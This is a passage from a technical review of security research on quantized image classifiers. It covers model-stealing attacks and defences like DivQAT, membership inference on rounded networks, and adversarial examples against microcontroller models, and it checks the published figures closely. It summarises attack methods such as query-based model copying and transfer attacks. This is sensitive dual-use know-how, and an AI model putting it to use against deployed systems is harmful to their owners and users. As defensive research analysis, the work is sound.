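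A more elaborate version of the attack uses the target's earlier predictions to learn which kinds of image to send next. When the images came from ImageNet, this version raised the surrogate's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points for three of the targets and lowered it by 3.1 points for the fourth. The targets and surrogates had all started from networks trained on ImageNet, which probably made copying easier. But the basic attack also worked on a commercial service that analyses faces. With $30 worth of queries, the surrogates reached 76 to 82 per cent of the service's accuracy. Researchers still use KnockoffNets as a standard test, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

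Attackers who have no suitable images can generate them. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, some attacks generate images that the target classifies with high confidence, while others look for images on which the target and the surrogate disagree. DFME and MAZE, two attacks from 2021, do the latter with an additional network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The target and the surrogate both classify each image. The attacker then adjusts the surrogate to agree with the target, and the generator to produce images on which the two still disagree.

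To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how a small change to an image would change the target's probabilities. Without the target's weights, they can only estimate this slope from extra queries, as the ZOO attack does, so the attacks need many queries. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) compared the three methods, allowing KnockoffNets 50,000 queries and DFME and MAZE 20 million each. On a device that classifies ten images a second, 50,000 queries take under an hour and a half and 20 million take 23 days. DFME and MAZE's reliance on estimated slopes is also a reason to expect that rounded activations would hinder them.

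### What ordinary quantization changes

Khaled and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). They quantized the networks with the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its tools for mobile devices support quantization-aware training only at 8 bits, according to *CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). For KnockoffNets, the attacker used CIFAR-100 images to copy the CIFAR-10 model and CIFAR-10 images to copy the others.

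The table gives error rates in per cent. Each cell lists the results for the full-precision target, the PTQ version and the QAT version, in that order. The last three columns show the surrogate's error on the target's task, so a low number means a successful attack.

| Dataset | Target's own error | KnockoffNets | DFME | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4 / 16.7 / 15.5 | 20.6 / 21.2 / 20.4 | 42.8 / 43.2 / 48.7 | 67.7 / 74.1 / 83.0 |
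| CIFAR-100 | 39.7 / 40.3 / 36.3 | 64.0 / 63.9 / 58.5 | 85.9 / 85.1 / 86.0 | 93.6 / 95.2 / 97.8 |
| GTSRB | 7.7 / 7.8 / 7.2 | 43.9 / 50.2 / 50.2 | 36.0 / 34.9 / 34.9 | 73.3 / 84.0 / 84.0 |
| SVHN | 5.8 / 5.9 / 5.8 | 9.2 / 9.2 / 9.2 | 6.9 / 6.5 / 6.6 | 7.2 / 49.9 / 6.6 |

On CIFAR-10, quantization changed the KnockoffNets surrogate's error by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, QAT made copying easier, cutting the surrogate's error from 64.0 to 58.5 per cent. This is probably due to QAT's further training rather than its rounding, because PTQ, which only rounds, left the error at 63.9 per cent. The further training also cut the target's own error by more than three points, and a surrogate is likely to learn better from a more accurate target.

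GTSRB is the only dataset on which quantization seems to have hindered KnockoffNets, and that result is doubtful. The PTQ and QAT targets have different errors, but their surrogates' errors are identical to the second decimal under each of the three attacks, which looks like a mistake in the published table. Similarly, on SVHN the KnockoffNets surrogate has the same error, 9.22 per cent, for all three targets and for a fourth that Khaled and colleagues quantized for mobile processors.

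MAZE's results vary too much to support a conclusion. On SVHN, its surrogate was wrong on 7 per cent of images when it copied the full-precision target, 50 per cent after PTQ and 7 per cent after QAT. If rounded activations had spoiled the slope estimates, both quantized targets should have been harder to copy. On CIFAR-100, the attack failed almost completely even at full precision, with an error of 94 per cent, where random guessing would give 99. DFME was steadier, and its error stayed within about a percentage point of the full-precision result for seven of the eight quantized targets. Khaled and colleagues give a single figure for each combination and no measure of variation between runs, so the exception on CIFAR-10 could be chance.

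### A defence built into the quantization

Since QAT retrains the network anyway, Khaled and colleagues use the retraining to make the network harder to copy. Their method, DivQAT, trains the quantized network to give the right answers with different probabilities from those of the full-precision model. It minimizes the loss

L = CE(y, Q) − α × KL(Q ‖ F)

where Q is the quantized model's list of probabilities, F is the full-precision model's list and y is the true label. CE is the cross-entropy, which keeps the answers right. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Fᵢ). It is zero when the two lists are the same and grows quickly when Q gives probability to classes that F almost rules out. The minus sign rewards such differences, and the developer sets the size of the reward with α.

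For example, suppose the full-precision model gives a training photo of a cat probabilities of 0.98 for cat, 0.015 for dog and 0.005 for fox. A quantized model that returns the same list has a loss of −ln 0.98 = 0.02. One that returns 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 has a higher cross-entropy, 0.36, but also a divergence of 0.69. Its loss is 0.18 when α = 0.25, so training favours the faithful list, but falls to −0.06 when α = 0.6, so training favours the distorted one. Both models classify the photo as a cat, but the distorted list ranks fox above dog, and a surrogate trained on it learns this false ranking.

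Khaled and colleagues limited the distortion by comparing each defended model's probabilities with those of a model trained with ordinary QAT. They kept the sum of the absolute differences below 0.6. This limit is generous, because it allows almost 30 percentage points to shift from one class to the others. The two lists of probabilities in the example differ by 0.56. An app that acts only on answers above a certain confidence could behave quite differently with a model distorted this much.

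On CIFAR-10, DivQAT raised the KnockoffNets surrogate's error by 3.1 points over ordinary QAT, from 20.4 to 23.5 per cent. But the target's error rose by 4.5 points, from 15.5 to 20.0 per cent, so the surrogate was closer to the target's accuracy than before. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate lost 6.8 points of accuracy and the target lost 6.1. The trade-off was much better on SVHN, where the surrogate lost almost 12 points and the target lost 3.5. On GTSRB, the surrogate lost 1.9 points, while the target became slightly more accurate.

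Khaled and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor, at most 3.7 points, but they measure it against the full-precision model. A developer who needs a quantized model would compare DivQAT with ordinary QAT, and by that comparison the loss reaches 6.1 points. The loss also depends on the settings. In the version for mobile processors, DivQAT lowered the CIFAR-100 target's accuracy by only 1.2 points and the surrogate's by 2.9.

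The defence worked far better against the attacks that generate their own images. On SVHN, it raised the error of DFME's surrogate from 7 to 84 per cent and that of MAZE's from 7 to 92 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Khaled and colleagues explain that these attacks use the target's probabilities both to train the surrogate and to decide which images to generate next, so misleading probabilities also spoil the later queries. The attacker can still switch to KnockoffNets, whose surrogate had an error of 21 per cent on the same target.

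### Adding noise to the output

Most other defences leave the network unchanged and alter the probabilities before the attacker sees them. Several are too demanding for a small device. MAD and GRAD² simulate the attacker's training to find the most damaging noise for each query, and Adaptive Misinformation needs a second network to recognize unusual inputs. Khaled and colleagues identify two that run fast enough and need no extra model. Reverse Sigmoid replaces the network's last step with a function that distorts the probabilities. Deception computes its noise with a simple formula. The same team, with a fourth author, introduced Deception in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023).

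An attacker can try all three attacks and keep the best surrogate, so a defence should be judged by its result against the most successful attack. Each cell in the next table gives the target's error and then the lowest surrogate error from the three attacks, both in per cent. The two noise defences run on top of ordinary QAT, with the same distortion limit as DivQAT.

| Dataset | QAT alone | Reverse Sigmoid | Deception | DivQAT |
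|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 / 20.4 | 15.5 / 21.8 | 15.6 / 24.2 | 20.0 / 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3 / 58.5 | 36.3 / 57.8 | 36.4 / 65.3 | 42.4 / 65.3 |
| GTSRB | 7.2 / 34.9 | 7.2 / 36.5 | 7.2 / 44.6 | 6.9 / 52.0 |
| SVHN | 5.8 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 5.9 | 5.8 / 13.5 | 9.3 / 21.0 |

Reverse Sigmoid gave practically no protection at this level of noise. Deception was slightly better than DivQAT on CIFAR-10 and equal to it on CIFAR-100, and it barely reduced the target's accuracy on any dataset. DivQAT beat Deception by about 7.5 points on GTSRB and SVHN, but it lowered the target's accuracy by 3.5 points on SVHN.

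The best results came from using DivQAT and Deception together. Khaled and colleagues tested the combination only against KnockoffNets, and the surrogate's error was 26.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 69.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. The target's error stayed within 0.7 percentage points of its error under ordinary QAT with Deception. For a developer who has to retrain the network anyway, these results make a better case for DivQAT than the results of using it without Deception.

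All these defences protect only soft labels. They leave most of the winning classes unchanged, so an attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the classes alone, with the loss of accuracy that Orekondy and colleagues measured. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that DivQAT might not work against hard-label attacks, which they did not test. A microcontroller that reports only the winning class has no probabilities to distort. On a phone, someone who controls the app's software could read the probabilities before a noise defence changes them. DivQAT does not have this weakness, because the distortion is in the weights.

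### Finding out who was in the training data

The confidence scores that help an attacker copy a model can also reveal what its developer trained it on. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record, such as a photo or a medical file, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on the records of a confidential drug trial, learning that a person's record was among them would show that the person took part.

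The attack works because networks tend to be more confident on inputs they have seen in training. In its simplest form, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the highest probability exceeds a threshold. An even cruder method, the gap attack, guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is right. If half of the records are members, the gap attack is correct on a share of

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

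of them. A model that is right on all its training images and on 70 per cent of new ones therefore gives away membership 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The first study of quantized models, *Towards Model Quantization on the Resilience Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kowalski, Famili and Lao, 2022), found that they leak less, but differences in training probably explain most of the apparent protection. The study used the threshold attack on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of the records that the attack labeled as members, 63 per cent really were members for the full-precision network, compared with 54 to 56 per cent for the quantized networks. But the full-precision network was right on 76 per cent of test images and the quantized ones on about 85 per cent, so the quantized networks had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy for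 the attack to exploit. The attack's figure was 56 per cent even for the network with 16-bit weights and activations, where rounding errors are tiny.

Quantization gave little protection in later experiments at the precisions developers normally use. Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, tried eight attacks on six quantization methods, with weights and activations at 2 to 8 bits. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 8-bit rounding had almost no effect. RMIA, an attack that compares the model's output on the record in question with its outputs on many random ones, was correct 87 per cent of the time at full precision. At 4 bits, it was correct 81 to 87 per cent of the time for five of the six methods and 70 per cent for the sixth. At 2 bits, most of the attacks were close to guessing, but the models were also useless. With two of the methods, ResNet-18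 correctly classified only about 1 per cent of its own training images.

The one clear exception was MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. Rounding it to 4 bits brought most attacks close to guessing when the training data came from CINIC-10, another set of small photos. Fu and colleagues found that rounding brought the model's uncertainty on members and non-members closer together in MobileNetV2, but left the two groups well apart in ResNet-18. The gap between training and test accuracy also shrank in MobileNetV2, which explains part of the effect. Rounding reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy more than ResNet-18's. The comparison covers only two networks, so it does not show that compact models in general are safer.

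Defences applied during training had a much larger effect than rounding. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network memorizes less. A 20 per cent dropout rate cut one attack's success on the full-precision ResNet-18 from 85 to 51 per cent. Ordinary 4-bit rounding without dropout lowered it only to 79 per cent. However, Fu and colleagues found that all the defences they tried reduced accuracy, and that combining them with quantization reduced it further.

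An average success rate can hide a few people whose data the attacker can be almost certain was used in training. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the share of training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. The attack it uses, LiRA, trains many similar models, half with a given record and half without, and checks which group the target model resembles. At full precision, LiRA found 38 per cent of the training records in CIFAR-100. Rounding to 4 bits changed little. With AdaRound, a form of PTQ that learns whether to round each weight up or down, the share fell to 22 per cent at 2 bits and to 0.3 per cent when each weight could take only three values (1.58 bits), while the classifier's accuracy dropped from 70 to 62 per cent.

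These 2-bit models remained usable, unlike many that Fu and colleagues tested, probably because Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights. With BRECQ, another PTQ method, the 2-bit CIFAR-100 model lost 0.4 points of accuracy. Very low precision can reduce leakage without ruining a model, but the result depends heavily on the method and the task. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset, rounding the weights to three values with AdaRound cut accuracy from 58 to 33 per cent. Keeping the last layer at 8 bits recovered most of the lost accuracy but increased leakage somewhat.

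Quantization can also make membership inference easier if the attacker can query both the original and the quantized model. Li and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on Mini-ImageNet and made an 8-bit version with quantization-aware training (QAT). When RMIA attacked the two models separately, it correctly judged whether an image was in the training set 67 and 66 per cent of the time. For the combined attack, the attacker trains their own model on similar data, quantizes it in the same way and records both versions' probabilities for images inside and outside its training set. The attacker then trains a second classifier on these pairs to distinguish members from non-members, and applies it to the probabilities from the two target models.

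The combined attack was correct 91 per cent of the time. When it wrongly labelled one in a thousand non-members as members, it found 81 per cent of the members, compared with 3 per cent for RMIA on either model alone. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and how the developer compressed it, and has data from the same source as the training set. An attacker could realistically obtain both versions of a published model. MobileNetV2, for example, is available from Hugging Face in 32-bit and 8-bit form. The result also depends on a capable second classifier, since a simple one (logistic regression) was correct only 61 per cent of the time. Part of the additional leakage may come from retraining rather than rounding, because QAT trains the network further on its original data.

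## Fooling classifiers on microcontrollers

An attacker trying to fool a camera on a microcontroller usually sees only the winning class, with no probabilities to guide the search. Rounding also seems to make the attack harder, because it can erase the many tiny changes to an image that make up an adversarial example. Several research teams have concluded that quantized classifiers are more robust than full-precision ones, meaning that an attacker has to change an image more to fool them. This holds for some attacks aimed directly at the quantized model, but an attacker can avoid most of the protection by preparing the examples on another model.

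### Rounding as a defence

Feature squeezing defends a network by reducing the number of colour levels in an image before the network classifies it. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, asked why rounding inside the network does not help in the same way. They trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and rounded its activations to between 1 and 5 bits. They then attacked it with FGSM, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels, the customary limit. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

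| Network | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Defensive quantization, FGSM | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

Ordinary rounding made the network easier to fool, even at 5 bits, where it barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. To find out why, Lin and colleagues compared the activations that 128 images and their adversarial versions produced after the first layer. Rounding to 3 bits shrank the difference between them when the attacker had changed the colour values by up to 3 levels, and enlarged it when the changes were bigger. The difference also grows from layer to layer, so a tiny change to the image can become large enough in deeper layers to make activations round to different values.

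Their remedy, defensive quantization, limits this growth. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs, and the constant of the whole network is at most the product of those of its layers. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 can enlarge a difference 58 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. Training therefore minimizes

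L = CE + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where CE is the usual cross-entropy, W is the weight matrix of a layer, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the constraint. If WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves the length of every difference unchanged.

With this constraint, the quantized networks withstood FGSM better than the full-precision network at every precision, which is the best result for rounding as a defence. But most of the improvement came from the constraint, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, from 39.3 to 49.1 per cent. Rounding added another 0.7 to 2.7 points.

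FGSM is also a weak attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it in small steps from a random starting point. With the same limit of 8 levels, PGD reduced accuracy to 1 per cent on the ordinary network and 4 per cent on a network with 1-bit defensive quantization. Defensive quantization was more useful as a supplement to adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data. Accuracy under PGD was 43 per cent with a one-step form of adversarial training alone and 50 per cent when defensive quantization was added.

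An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as the gradient masking that Bernhard and colleagues traced to rounded activations.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated a check for gradient masking. They repeated an earlier defence that rounds activations to 2 bits after passing them through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Under a direct PGD attack, the network kept 71.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.5 for a full-precision network trained in the same way. Adversarial examples made on a separate network and then transferred left the rounded network at 61.6 per cent and the full-precision one at 65.6. A direct attack uses the target's own gradients and should do at least as well as a transferred one. If the transferred attack does more damage, the direct attack has probably run into gradient masking, and its failure is weak evidence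 about the decision boundary.

### Ten attacks on three small networks

Costa and Pinto (2024) ran the most thorough tests on microcontroller models, reported in *David and Goliath*. They used three small networks: a classifier for CIFAR-10, a person detector trained on Visual Wake Words, and a classifier of coffee plant diseases. After training, they made 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each network by rounding its weights and activations, in the format of Google's software for microcontrollers. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 88.3 per cent at 32 bits, 88.2 at 16 and 87.5 at 8.

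Costa and Pinto ran six of their ten attacks on the 32-bit network and transferred the resulting images to the quantized one, because these attacks need the model's gradients, which this format does not provide. The other four attacks work by querying the model, and the researchers used them both directly and by transfer. Besides ZOO, these are the Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA. The Square Attack adds random square patches of colour to the image and uses the model's output probabilities to keep those that increase its error. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only hard labels. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, while GeoDA treats the boundary near the image as flat and looks for the shortest way across it.

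Two common measures of how much an attack has changed an image are L∞, the largest change to any colour value, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The Square Attack has a version for each. The table shows the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10, in per cent, so low numbers mean successful attacks.

| Attack | Direct, 32-bit | Direct, 8-bit | Made on 32-bit, tried on 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
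| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square, L2 | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | – | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0 | – | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |

ZOO and the L∞ Square Attack had little effect when run directly on the 8-bit network. But for ZOO and both versions of the Square Attack, examples made on the 32-bit network did more damage to the 8-bit network than examples made on the 8-bit network itself. By Lin and colleagues' check, this points to gradient masking, and Costa and Pinto reach the same conclusion. They also estimated the gradients of the three CIFAR-10 versions from nearby inputs and found that 70 per cent of the estimates were zero at 32 bits, 73 per cent at 16 and 88 per cent at 8.

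The Square Attack does not estimate slopes, but it relies on changes in the output probabilities. If an 8-bit model outputs 255/256 for the right class both before and after a patch, the attack gets no useful signal and discards the patch. This probably explains much of its failure. At 16 bits, where the steps are far finer, the L∞ version cut accuracy to 16.4 per cent. Costa and Pinto also tuned the attacks on the 32-bit networks and reused those settings at lower precision, which somewhat favoured the quantized networks.

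### The distance to the boundary

The hard-label attacks give a stronger argument for real robustness. They fooled the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network about as often as the 32-bit one but changed the images much more. The average L2 distance between the original image and the Boundary Attack's result rose from 0.19 at 32 bits to 1.38 at 8 bits, and from 7.15 to 25.56 on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto conclude that inputs lie farther from the decision boundary when precision is lower. They also cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues in which the average distance increases as the weights lose precision.

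*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, tested networks with 1 to 16 bits against five attacks. Some of the attacks often succeeded even at low precision, but fooling quantized networks generally required larger changes to the images, which make the altered images easier to detect.

These distances depend on how well the attack performed as well as on where the decision boundary lies. The Boundary Attack moves towards the original image for a fixed number of iterations, 500 in Costa and Pinto's tests. According to the Fraunhofer study, it leaves a larger distortion when it has fewer iterations. If rounding slows its progress, it will stop farther from the original even when the boundary has not moved.

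Another of Costa and Pinto's results shows that this happened. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They limited it to a change of 0.004 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one level out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the L2 distance could not exceed 0.004 × √3,072 = 0.22. The attack still cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 87.5 to 9.8 per cent, so a boundary must lie within 0.22 of nearly nine in ten of the images the network had classified correctly. The Boundary Attack's average distance of 1.38 is more than six times that.

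Any real gain in robustness from rounding must be much smaller than the direct attacks suggest. The transferred AutoAttack examples left the CIFAR-10 network with 7.1 per cent accuracy at 32 bits, 8.0 at 16 and 9.8 at 8. The person detector's accuracy was 1.3 per cent at 32 bits and 2.2 at 8, and the coffee classifier's was 6.0 at 32 bits and 9.5 at 8. The 8-bit networks may be slightly more robust, or their accuracy may be higher only because the attacker made the examples for a slightly different network.

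Costa and Pinto also support their conclusion with DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just far enough to cross the nearest decision boundary. Its examples fooled the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, but the 8-bit network still classified 78.4 per cent of them correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the 8-bit network's boundary is farther away, but it could just as well be in a slightly different place.

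The two-weight classifier shows why. With a = 1, the original boundary is at b = 0.577 and the 4-bit boundary is at b = 0.5. An attacker can fool the original by moving inputs from above its boundary to just below it, at b = 0.576. The 4-bit version still classifies these inputs correctly, because 0.576 is above its boundary. If b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this protects 42 per cent of all inputs. Yet the average distance to the boundary along b is slightly smaller in the 4-bit version, 0.250 instead of 0.256.

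Many of DeepFool's changes would also be lost in an ordinary image file, because they averaged about a quarter of a colour level and converting an image to 8-bit colour erases any change of less than half a level. AutoAttack's changes averaged 0.8 of a level and the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack's averaged 1.1, and both attacks transferred well. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA made larger changes than DeepFool but transferred badly even to the 16-bit network, which still classified 63 and 66 per cent of their examples correctly. Rounding errors are tiny at 16 bits, so these examples must have lain almost exactly on the 32-bit network's boundary. An attacker who plans to transfer an example therefore has good reason to push it well past the boundary.

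A larger average distance to the decision boundary would not necessarily help the defender, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the boundary is close. *TREND* (2020), a study of transfer between quantized classifiers, found that rounding the input image moved the boundary farther away in most directions, but transferred attacks still produced adversarial examples. Rounding the image to 1 or 2 bits made these attacks noticeably less successful.

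One of Costa and Pinto's measurements seems to contradict the good transfer of AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 and the person detector, they report that the slopes of the 32-bit networks were at right angles to those of the 16-bit and 8-bit versions, with a cosine of 0.00. For the coffee classifier, the cosine was 0.99. If the slopes were at right angles, steps along the 32-bit network's slopes should have had little effect on the rounded versions. But AutoAttack relies largely on those slopes and worked almost equally well on all three versions. The rounded networks also differed from the 32-bit ones only by small errors, so a flaw in the measurement seems more likely than a real misalignment.

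### Defences after rounding

Costa and Pinto also tried six defences. Four change the training. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the soft labels of the first so that its outputs change less sharply with the input. PGD adversarial training adds examples made with PGD to the training data. Sinkhorn adversarial training is a later variant with a different loss, and ensemble adversarial training takes its examples from other networks. The other two defences clean the image before classification. Feature squeezing was combined here with a smoothing filter, and Pixel Defend uses a second network to reconstruct the image. The researchers applied the training defences at 32 bits and then rounded the network.

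The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network in per cent, first on unaltered images and then on examples transferred from a 32-bit network.

| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 | 65.7 | 5.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 | 73.2 | 18.0 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3 | 72.3 | 19.0 |
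| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 83.0 | 70.6 | 71.4 |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9 | 55.2 | 58.6 |

Adversarial training still protected networks after rounding. With PGD adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.3 per cent at 32 bits and 73.2 at 8. Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy stays within 20 points of the undefended network's normal accuracy. They report that every defence that succeeded at 32 bits also succeeded after rounding, but their tables contain several exceptions. The only one among the training defences is a coffee classifier with Sinkhorn adversarial training, whose accuracy under GeoDA was 93.6 per cent at 32 bits, 6.4 at 16 and 86.8 at 8. The 6.4 may be a misprint, since it is exactly 100 minus 93.6. The cleaning defences have more exceptions. With Pixel Defend, for example, the CIFAR-10 network's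 accuracy under GeoDA was 78.8 per cent at 32 bits but only 37.5 at 8, although GeoDA also changed the images more at 8 bits. Adversarial training may protect less at much lower precisions. Song and colleagues, whose work Costa and Pinto summarize, found that adversarially trained networks with weights below 5 bits were easier to fool than their full-precision equivalents.

However, adversarial training lowered the 8-bit person detector's accuracy on unaltered photos from 91.0 to 78.5 per cent, although the coffee classifier's accuracy fell by only a point. It also protects mainly against changes of the size used in training, here about two colour levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the images more, by nearly three levels on average, and left the adversarially trained network with 18 per cent accuracy.

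Feature squeezing faced a much easier test than the training defences, so its apparent lead in the table does not show that it is the best defence. For the training defences, Costa and Pinto attacked the defended 32-bit network and transferred the examples. For the two cleaning defences, they reused examples made for an undefended network, so the attacker did not know about the filter. When Lin and colleagues directly attacked a full-precision network defended by feature squeezing, PGD reduced its accuracy to 2 per cent at a limit of 8 levels, compared with 1 per cent without the defence. Even against the uninformed attacker, squeezing failed on the larger coffee images, where AutoAttack reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 14.4 per cent.

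The choice of defence also depends on the chip. Pixel Defend's second network has more than 2 million weights and does not fit on a typical microcontroller. The smoothing filter in feature squeezing needs a chip with extra hardware for signal processing. Adversarial training adds no work once the model is on the device, which is why Costa and Pinto prefer defences applied during training.

### Copying the model first

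In Costa and Pinto's transfer tests, the attacker has the 32-bit network from which the developer made the 8-bit one, but someone attacking a commercial camera usually does not have that network. Huckelberry and colleagues therefore combined two established techniques: they trained a copy of the 8-bit model on its hard labels and then attacked the copy. The copy runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it has smooth gradients, which the 8-bit model lacks.

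The attacker copied the model with a method called Copycat CNN. A second microcontroller replaced the camera, sent 50,000 images to the target and read the predicted class from its output pin. The attacker then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for ten passes on the images and the target's answers. On CIFAR-10, this surrogate's fidelity was 82.7 per cent for the 8-bit target and 83.0 per cent for the 32-bit version. With MobileNetV1 as the surrogate, the figures were 83.8 and 83.4 per cent. Rounding made almost no difference, as expected, because 8-bit rounding changes few of the predicted classes and the attacker uses only those.

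For the second step, Huckelberry and colleagues used the surrogate to make adversarial versions of 1,000 test images, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels, and tried them on both targets. PGD lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent and the 32-bit network's from 84.8 to 40.2 per cent. FGSM lowered accuracy to 50.0 and 51.1 per cent respectively. With 1,000 images, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

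The attacker's choice of images makes it hard to tell how much the queries contributed. The researchers sent all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to a target trained on those same images. The target probably classified most of them correctly, so its answers would have been close to the labels published with the dataset. An attacker might have trained a similar surrogate on those labels without querying the device. Lin and colleagues made PGD examples on a separately trained network, also without querying the target, and cut the accuracy of a full-precision Wide ResNet from 94.8 to 64 per cent. Huckelberry and colleagues do not compare their attack with one that uses no queries.

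Queries matter more when the developer's training images are private, because an attacker then has to collect similar images and query the target to label them. Unrelated images may also work, as with KnockoffNets, though hard labels make the copied model less accurate.

### What is specific to quantized models

The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues did nearly the same damage to the 8-bit and 32-bit networks, and they write that the examples transfer "equally well" to both. These results do not support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware.

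They base their argument on a comparison with direct attacks, using figures for those attacks from Costa and Pinto. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Target | Two-step PGD | Square, L∞ | Square, L2 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 44.6 | 82.2 | 41.0 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 47.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 81.0 |
| Person detector, 32-bit | 12.1 | 53.7 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
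| Person detector, 8-bit | 10.4 | 5.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 |

Against the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, the L∞ Square Attack does almost twice as much damage as the two-step attack. Against the 8-bit network it does almost none, so the two-step attack looks much better by comparison. Huckelberry and colleagues say their two-step attack behaves as if the target were always quantized and is therefore poorly suited to a full-precision one. But the surrogate is full-precision in both cases, and the attack on it is the same. A simpler explanation is that examples made on an imperfect copy are usually weaker than those from a good direct attack, and that rounding disables some direct attacks.

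The comparison is also uneven because the two-step attack could change each colour value by 8 levels, while Costa and Pinto limited the L∞ Square Attack to just under 4. This larger limit may explain part of the two-step attack's 42-point lead on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. The Boundary Attack, which uses the same hard labels as the two-step attack, lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 81 points, but it changed some colour values by about 20 levels and needs thousands of queries per image.

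Adversarial examples transfer much better when they are made on a model more similar to the target. Costa and Pinto made L∞ Square Attack examples on the original 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, and these lowered the 8-bit version's accuracy by 57.6 points, with a perturbation limit half that of the two-step attack. AutoAttack lowered it by 77.7 points with changes of a single level. An attacker who can obtain the original, for example because the developer built the product on a published model, therefore has little reason to copy it through queries.

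The two-step attack was much weaker on person detection. PGD reduced the 8-bit detector's accuracy from 86.1 to 75.7 per cent, and FGSM to 73.4. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a classifier with only two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attacker has to change images more to cross it. But the transferred AutoAttack examples, with changes of about one level, cut the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector from 91.0 to 2.2 per cent, so the boundary was close to nearly every photo and the two-step attack failed to find it.

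A poor surrogate is the more likely reason. The best one for this target agreed with it on 82.1 per cent of photos but was right on only 72.0 per cent, compared with the target's 85.6. If all three figures come from the same photos, the surrogate copied about six in every seven of the target's mistakes and added many of its own. The attacker had used only about half as many images for queries as the target was trained on. Huckelberry and colleagues mention the smaller number of images and the limited information in a yes-or-no answer as possible causes.

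They also describe their method as the only effective one against a person detector that outputs only hard labels, because the Boundary Attack and GeoDA failed completely. Both attacks also failed on the 32-bit detector, so rounding was not the cause. An attacker can normally start the Boundary Attack from any photo of the other class, so a total failure is surprising and suggests a problem with the set-up.

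### From a copied model to a working attack

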